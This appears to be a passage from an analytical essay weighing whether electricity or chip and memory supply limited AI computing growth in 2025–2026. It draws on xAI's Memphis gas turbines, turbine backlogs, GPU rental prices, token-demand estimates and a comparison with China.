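xAI went further than any other company to avoid waiting. People had told it that its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, would take two years, and it reportedly finished in 122 days, according to Epoch AI. Ostrovsky puts the site's capacity at 140 MW. The grid could supply only 8 MW at first, so without the gas turbines most of the chips could not have run.

xAI has not published what the turbines cost. For a rough idea, Newkirk and colleagues estimate that small gas plants of 10 to 20 MW produce electricity for 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose xAI paid 30 cents when grid power would have cost 8. At 80 percent use, a 140 MW site would then have paid about $18 million a month extra. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and at $2.40 an hour those would rent for $175 million a month. Even at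 this high guess, the premium was about a tenth of what the computing was worth.

The turbines did not account for all of the 20 months saved. The two-year estimate covered the whole project, and xAI avoided constructing a building by putting its chips in a former appliance factory. A company that had to construct one would have saved less time with the same turbines, because they would have sat unused until the building was ready.

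xAI also saved time on air permits. American law sets heavy permitting requirements for a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI writes that xAI "may have" started using turbines before it had permits. The company treated them as temporary equipment that did not need one. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site opened, and environmental lawyers had by then counted 35 from the air.

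The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that University of Tennessee researchers did for TIME, which found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines. No estimate of what xAI paid includes the effect on those neighbors. A company that fitted controls and waited for its permit would have paid more and started later. Memphis shows how fast a company can get power when it has money, an empty factory and a tolerant regulator, but few developers have all three.

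### Who followed

For some time, almost nobody paid to get power sooner. Around the end of 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that every major AI cluster except Musk's ran on grid power. So most of the industry was still relying on utilities when Nadella complained about a lack of warm shells, or data center buildings ready for chips.

Orders then grew quickly. In June 2026, *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecast that more than half of the data-center capacity added each year would use on-site power by 2028, for a total of 40 GW or more. In September, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counted 75 GW of binding orders in the supply chain for on-site power equipment. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, which sells this research and is proud of predicting the trend,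 so its forecasts deserve some caution.

Still, a binding order is much better evidence than a place in a large-load queue, because the buyer has to pay. Companies would be unlikely to order 75 GW of generating equipment unless they expected grid power to arrive late and expected to have chips to run. Some of the orders may be precautionary, since the table above shows that a generator pays for itself if it prevents even a few months of delay.

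Offering power does not guarantee that a data center will find tenants, however. Fermi, a startup planning a huge gas-powered AI campus in Texas, went public in October 2025 with no revenue and no announced customers. Latitude Media reported that its shares fell 34 percent in one day that December, after a prospective tenant ended a $150 million deal to help pay for construction. If AI companies had lacked only power, Fermi should have found another tenant easily, although tenants might also have doubted that its plants would be ready on time.

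### When the turbines are sold out too

One objection to Epoch's argument is that manufacturers have already sold their turbines years ahead. Breakthrough Energy's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power* described the supply chain as backlogged until 2030. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years depending on the turbine model, though the fastest manufacturer quoted three years.

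Suppose factories can make 20 GW of turbines a year and customers want 30 GW. A data-center developer who pays double can move to the front of the line and start computing sooner, but the factories still make 20 GW, so another customer waits longer. If every AI company bids more, they all pay more for the same turbines, and as a group they don't get power any sooner.

How much this matters depends on who loses their place in line. If it is a foreign utility or a factory, the AI industry gains power, and there are many such buyers to outbid. That supports Epoch's argument about AI, even though it adds no electricity to the world. If it is another AI company, the industry gains nothing. If it is an American utility, one data center gets power now, but the grid may have fewer plants to serve other customers in 2029.

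High prices can also bring in new supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe new companies entering the market for on-site gas equipment, including Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. Solar panels and batteries don't depend on turbine factories. But new production lines take time, so paying more could help a site opening in 2028 much more than one that needed power in 2025. Newkirk and colleagues expect companies to use up the rental turbines and spare plants that helped the companies that moved first.

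If idle chips lose so much money, Microsoft should have been renting turbines at almost any price in October 2025. Perhaps it had few idle chips, or lacked buildings rather than electricity, in which case turbines would not have helped. It may also have found that no turbine could arrive before the grid connection. Its promise to become carbon negative by 2030 also makes gas less attractive to it than to xAI. Its failure to rent turbines is mild evidence against it having a large stock of chips that lacked only electricity.

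The objection is stronger for the 2030s. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Kirsten Horton (2026), who worked in the British government's energy department for eight years, argues that companies need to invest much more in energy now. Horton starts from a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold increase would take them to 500 GW in 2035. They would then use more electricity than all American customers buy today, and companies could not get that much on short notice by paying a premium.

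But at 2,000 watts per chip, using 500 GW would also take 250 million chips, about 50 times London Economics' estimate of world output in 2025. Her calculation shows that the present rate of growth can't continue without enormous investment in electricity, but not that a shortage of electricity would stop that growth before a shortage of chip factories or money did.

### Power that data centers have but do not use for computing

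A company that needs more power can first look for savings in its own data centers. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for only about 40 percent of the power an AI data center uses. Most of the rest goes to the other processors, storage and network equipment that GPUs need to work, so cooling and electrical losses are the more obvious place to save. Epoch AI's cost model assumes this overhead adds 14 percent to the power the computing equipment uses, which leaves about 877 MW for that equipment at a site that can draw 1 GW. Halving the overhead would free enough power for about 6.5 percent more equipment, which would help but not end a shortage.

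Sites could also use more of the power capacity they already have. The 131 MW power system in the Newkirk study serves a site that uses about 100 MW on average, which leaves almost a quarter of the capacity idle. An owner with spare chips could install more than the system can run at full power and limit how much each one draws. Running a chip somewhat below its maximum power usually cuts its speed by a smaller percentage than its power, so the site would get more computing from the same connection.

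If operators with long waits for grid power leave that capacity unused, they probably find it harder to get more chips than more power, or they have no racks and cooling for more chips. There are also ordinary engineering reasons to leave it unused. Thousands of chips raise and lower their power draw together within milliseconds during training, as Newkirk and colleagues explain, so some of the margin protects the equipment. Engineers also finished designing many current sites before anyone knew how long the wait for power would be.

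Companies can also save money by accepting slightly less reliable power. In the Newkirk study, raising an off-grid solar site's availability from 90 to 99 percent of hours avoids losing computing worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which justified the cost in almost every climate. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth only about 2 cents more, which did not cover the cost of the extra panels and batteries at any location.

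## How scarce chips and memory were in the same years

Companies that ordered generators so they could start sooner expected to have chips to run on them. But power could replace chips as the main limit only if chips were easy to get. In 2025 they were fairly easy to get, at least for customers who rented them. In 2026 chips and memory ran short, and there was no clear sign of the shortage easing until November.

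### Wafers, packaging and memory

Factories made many more AI chips every year, but not enough to meet demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In June 2026, JPMorgan forecast that shipments would rise from 10.1 million chips in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (quoted by Parekh, 2026, in the investment newsletter *AI*). The 2025 figure is about twice the one London Economics used to check forecasts of electricity demand, though JPMorgan may have counted smaller chips.

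The best-known shortage in 2023 and 2024 was in packaging, but by early 2026 the complaints were mostly about wafers and memory. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) listed shortages of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, high-bandwidth memory and two kinds of ordinary memory. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in April 2026 that TSMC's most advanced factories were running at full capacity. Neither article lists packaging as a separate shortage. The packaging shortage may have eased, or it may have mattered less because wafers and memory ran out first.

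All three makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold most of their 2026 supply by April, The Economist reported, and demand was expected to exceed supply for at least three more years. Rising prices also point to a shortage, so the evidence doesn't rest only on sellers, who like to say they are sold out. SemiAnalysis' memory model projected that contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory would reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. By the summer, memory cost ten times as much as a year earlier, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a less careful source.

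Ordinary memory became expensive partly because AI chips take up capacity in the same factories. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that memory makers wanted to expand but lacked clean-room space, and that only a handful of companies can build such plants. Central processors also ran short. Morgan Stanley estimated that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, need one central processor for every GPU, while chatbots need one for every twelve.

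The suppliers expanded more slowly than their customers. The Economist compared planned capital spending for 2026 with spending in 2024:

| | 2024 | 2026 (planned) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest cloud companies | $234 billion | $677 billion | 190% |
| About 50 hardware suppliers | $153 billion | $223 billion | 45% |

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch. Part of what cloud companies spend goes to higher prices and Nvidia's profits, which require no new factories, and a factory built in one year makes chips for many years. But there is still a clear mismatch. TSMC planned to invest about $55 billion in 2026, a third more than in 2025, but its investment had fallen from around half of its sales in 2022 to a third. Heim attributes this caution to the risk that new factories would stand partly empty.

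AI companies could still outbid other buyers for TSMC's wafers, but chips that go to the highest bidder are not plentiful.

### What it cost to rent an H100

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022 and has the longest price history of any major AI chip. Most customers rent it from large clouds or "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in AI chips. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers every month and publishes the middle half of the prices they report. The figures below, in dollars per chip per hour, come from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

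| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | Sold out | 2.83 |
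| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

The middle of the range for one-year contracts rose 38 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The Economist, whose comparison starts in November, put the rise at around 30 percent. The composite index showed none of this rise because it gives most weight to the big clouds, and providers often leave posted prices unchanged for months while their spare capacity disappears.

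SemiAnalysis sells this data and arranges some rentals itself, so it benefits when people think the market is tight. But its account includes details that would be odd to invent, such as customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, some for another four years.

Chips already running in powered buildings were at their cheapest to rent that October, the same month that Nadella said he had chips he couldn't plug in. If the whole industry had been short of such buildings, those rents should have been high. Rent on the newer Nvidia B200 also fell, from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later that year, according to a Financial Times report cited in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* estimated that owners renting out H100s on demand needed about $2.85 an hour to beat the stock market. Many were charging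 less.

Microsoft could still have been short of power, because it wanted very large clusters of the newest chips close to its other data centers, and a neocloud with a few hundred spare H100s couldn't provide that. But low chip rents are hard to reconcile with an industry-wide shortage of power in late 2025.

The newest H100 figures show no return to those rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual neocloud deals was at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. Both measures differ from the SemiAnalysis survey, so the exact change since April is uncertain. The advertised median also comes from only 36 listings.

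### Prices that separate a chip shortage from a power shortage

Chips were expensive to rent in 2026, so there was no glut of computing. But the rent covers a chip's power connection as well as the chip, so there could still have been a glut of chips without power. Separate prices for each input are more useful for judging which was scarce.

| | If chips are scarce | If powered buildings are scarce |
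|---|---|---|
| Rent on a running chip | High | High |
| Price of a server that is not yet installed | High | Low |
| Rent on an empty powered building | Low | High |
| What owners do with old chips | Keep them running | Replace them with efficient new ones |

SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 server makers raised prices by considerably more than their component costs had risen, and that some operators delayed or abandoned installations as a result. This price increase is the best evidence that hardware was scarce, because a company with a stock of unusable servers would not expect to get more for them. Part of the increase, however, may reflect server makers protecting themselves against the next rise in memory prices.

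The four-year renewals of H100 contracts also suggest a chip shortage. But an owner might keep old chips because the building lacks the liquid cooling that Nvidia's newest racks need, or because the old chips still suit the customer. Ornn, a company that sells price data, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that models anyone can download and run have kept older GPUs useful.

Rent on powered buildings also rose, however. SemiAnalysis lists data-center space and gas turbines, along with memory, among the things that had become more expensive, and CBRE's vacancy rate of 1.4 percent also suggests that finished space was scarce. So the market was short of both chips and powered buildings. When demand for computing grows faster than the supply of both, companies bid up the prices of both.

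Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there were not enough chips to fill the data centers being built. Six months earlier, Nadella had said that Microsoft had more chips than its data centers could take, and both statements could have been true.

Prices also understate how scarce computing was because, according to Heim, AI companies preferred to limit their customers' use rather than charge more. In March 2026, Anthropic began restricting its service at busy hours, and OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, to free computing capacity for more profitable products. On April 20, Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding assistant. These restrictions are good evidence that computing was scarce, but they don't show which input, such as chips or power, was in short supply.

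### Token demand and serving capacity

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) tried to measure the shortage directly by comparing how many tokens people wanted with how many the world's chips could produce. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

To estimate supply, Epoch imagined that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose design is public. A chip handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, at a speed that depends mainly on the processor. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the model from high-bandwidth memory again for each token, so the speed of this stage depends mainly on the memory. Epoch calculated the time for each stage, allowed for two common techniques that speed up the work, and adjusted the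 result to match 111 real test runs. The adjustment lowered the estimated output of a rack of 72 chips from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Long prompts reduce the chips' output. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is realistic for some programming work.

Demand is harder to estimate. In one method, Epoch assumed that every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, which gave between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. To estimate growth in demand, it looked at the tokens processed by Google and by all providers together. Both had been rising about tenfold a year, while serving capacity was rising 3.4-fold.

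At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of about 2.9 a year. The next table applies that factor to Epoch's ranges to show how long supply would last from the end of 2025, assuming demand was already at the stated level then.

| Input per request | Capacity, tokens a second | If demand was 200 million | If demand was 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
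| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

The answer therefore ranges from "already" to 2030. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It did not know how large the models behind current demand were, and growth in tokens may have come mostly from small models that need little computing. Price cuts also raised demand. Two other omissions offset each other. The calculation included only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing, but it also did not subtract computing used for research and development. Heim cites reports that this use takes around 60 percent, which leaves about 40 percent for serving customers.

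Average token prices have fallen so far, although Epoch expected a crunch to raise the price of tokens from large models. Firms paid 41 percent less per token in September 2026 than in March, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Roytburg (2026), *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Some of that drop could come from firms switching to smaller models, which Epoch had also predicted. But Parekh reports that Anthropic's own token prices fell 49 percent from late August, while rents on B200 chips rose 48 percent.

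Chip rents and token prices can diverge like this because AI companies absorb the difference. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He adds that customers' use of AI surged while their spending on it slowed sharply. Part of the tenfold growth in demand therefore happened while prices were falling, and might not last if prices rose.

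None of this can show whether chips or power was the limit. Epoch's supply figure counts chips sold and assumes they are all running. If some had no electricity, which the model doesn't account for, the real capacity was lower and the crunch was closer.

### Why chips sold cannot be matched with power in use

In principle, subtracting the power of the AI data centers in operation from the power needed by all the chips sold should show how many chips were idle. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW for the end of 2025 cannot be used for the data centers' power because it also comes from chip sales, so the subtraction would give zero however many chips were idle.

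The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) used the same database but reported that the chips needed over 10 GW. Dividing 30 GW by Epoch's overhead multiplier of 2.5 gives 12 GW, so the lower figure probably covers the chips alone, and the gap between 10 and 30 GW does not represent chips without power.

Even the number of chips sold is an estimate, because most companies don't publish it. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Companies record that revenue when they ship the chips, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

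That delay matters a lot in a fast-growing industry, because a large share of all chips ever sold were sold recently. Suppose the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year. The power needed to run all chips sold then grows about 1.8-fold a year. If every chip takes two months from sale to first use, the chips waiting at any moment account for about 9 percent of that power, or nearly 3 GW out of 30. With a four-month delay, they account for 18 percent, or more than 5 GW. A company could therefore have many chips in boxes without any shortage of power.

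Counting data centers would be an independent check. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI data centers it had located held 46 percent of the AI computing sold worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The rest could be in data centers Epoch has not found, in transit, or in storage. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), captured only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Coverage has improved mostly because researchers have found more sites, but the estimate is still far too uncertain to reveal a stock of idle chips equal to, say, a tenth of all sales.

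### Rents soften in November 2026

In late November 2026, SpaceX, which runs the Memphis data centers that xAI built, cut its rate for smaller customers renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh, who collected the reports, adds that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX offered those chips to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Ornn's index of rental deals had fallen 16 percent for the H200 since early November and 24 percent for the newer B300 since mid-October.

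On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Three days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI developers might have committed to more servers than they could use. One cause was a new American rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers. SemiAnalysis expected the rule to send more chips to the United States.

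Rents on running chips fell while servers went unsold, which suggests weaker demand for computing or more of it on offer. If the servers had gone unsold because buyers had nowhere to plug them in, rents should have stayed high, since running chips already had power. SpaceX also tried to find new tenants for its H200s instead of replacing them, although a company very short of power would have wanted their electricity for newer chips.

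The fall was small compared with the earlier rise. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial report from December 4, describes GPU rents as broadly stable. It quotes Ornn's price for a B200 at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months before. Ornn's prices are much higher than those in SemiAnalysis' composite index, so only changes within the same index are informative.

The same report mentions investors' fear that chip makers will soon produce more chips than data centers can install. If that happens in 2027, power, or at least powered buildings, may become the main limit. That would not show that power was the limit in 2025 or 2026.

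### China has the power but not the chips

China added nearly 2,000 GW of generating capacity between 2020 and 2026 and the United States roughly 200 GW, according to the writer Dan Wang in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026). Yet the United States has about seven times as much AI computing as China. Epoch AI's estimates from customs records give the same ratio. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

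Individual sites differ even more. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Wang attributes China's shortage of computing to American export controls on chips. The comparison shows that abundant electricity does not produce computing without chips. It is much weaker evidence about the United States, because the two countries differ in so many other ways:

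- Beijing also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips, to create a market for Chinese ones.
- American AI companies earn far more revenue, so they would probably buy more chips even if China faced no export controls.
- Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce well below their rated output on average, and factories and homes use most of the electricity.
- Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and smuggled others. The first kind does not appear in China's total, and customs records can miss the second.

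A more informative comparison would be with a country that had plenty of spare power and could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted. If data centers there filled up much faster than those in Texas or Virginia, American companies would have a good case that electricity was holding them back.
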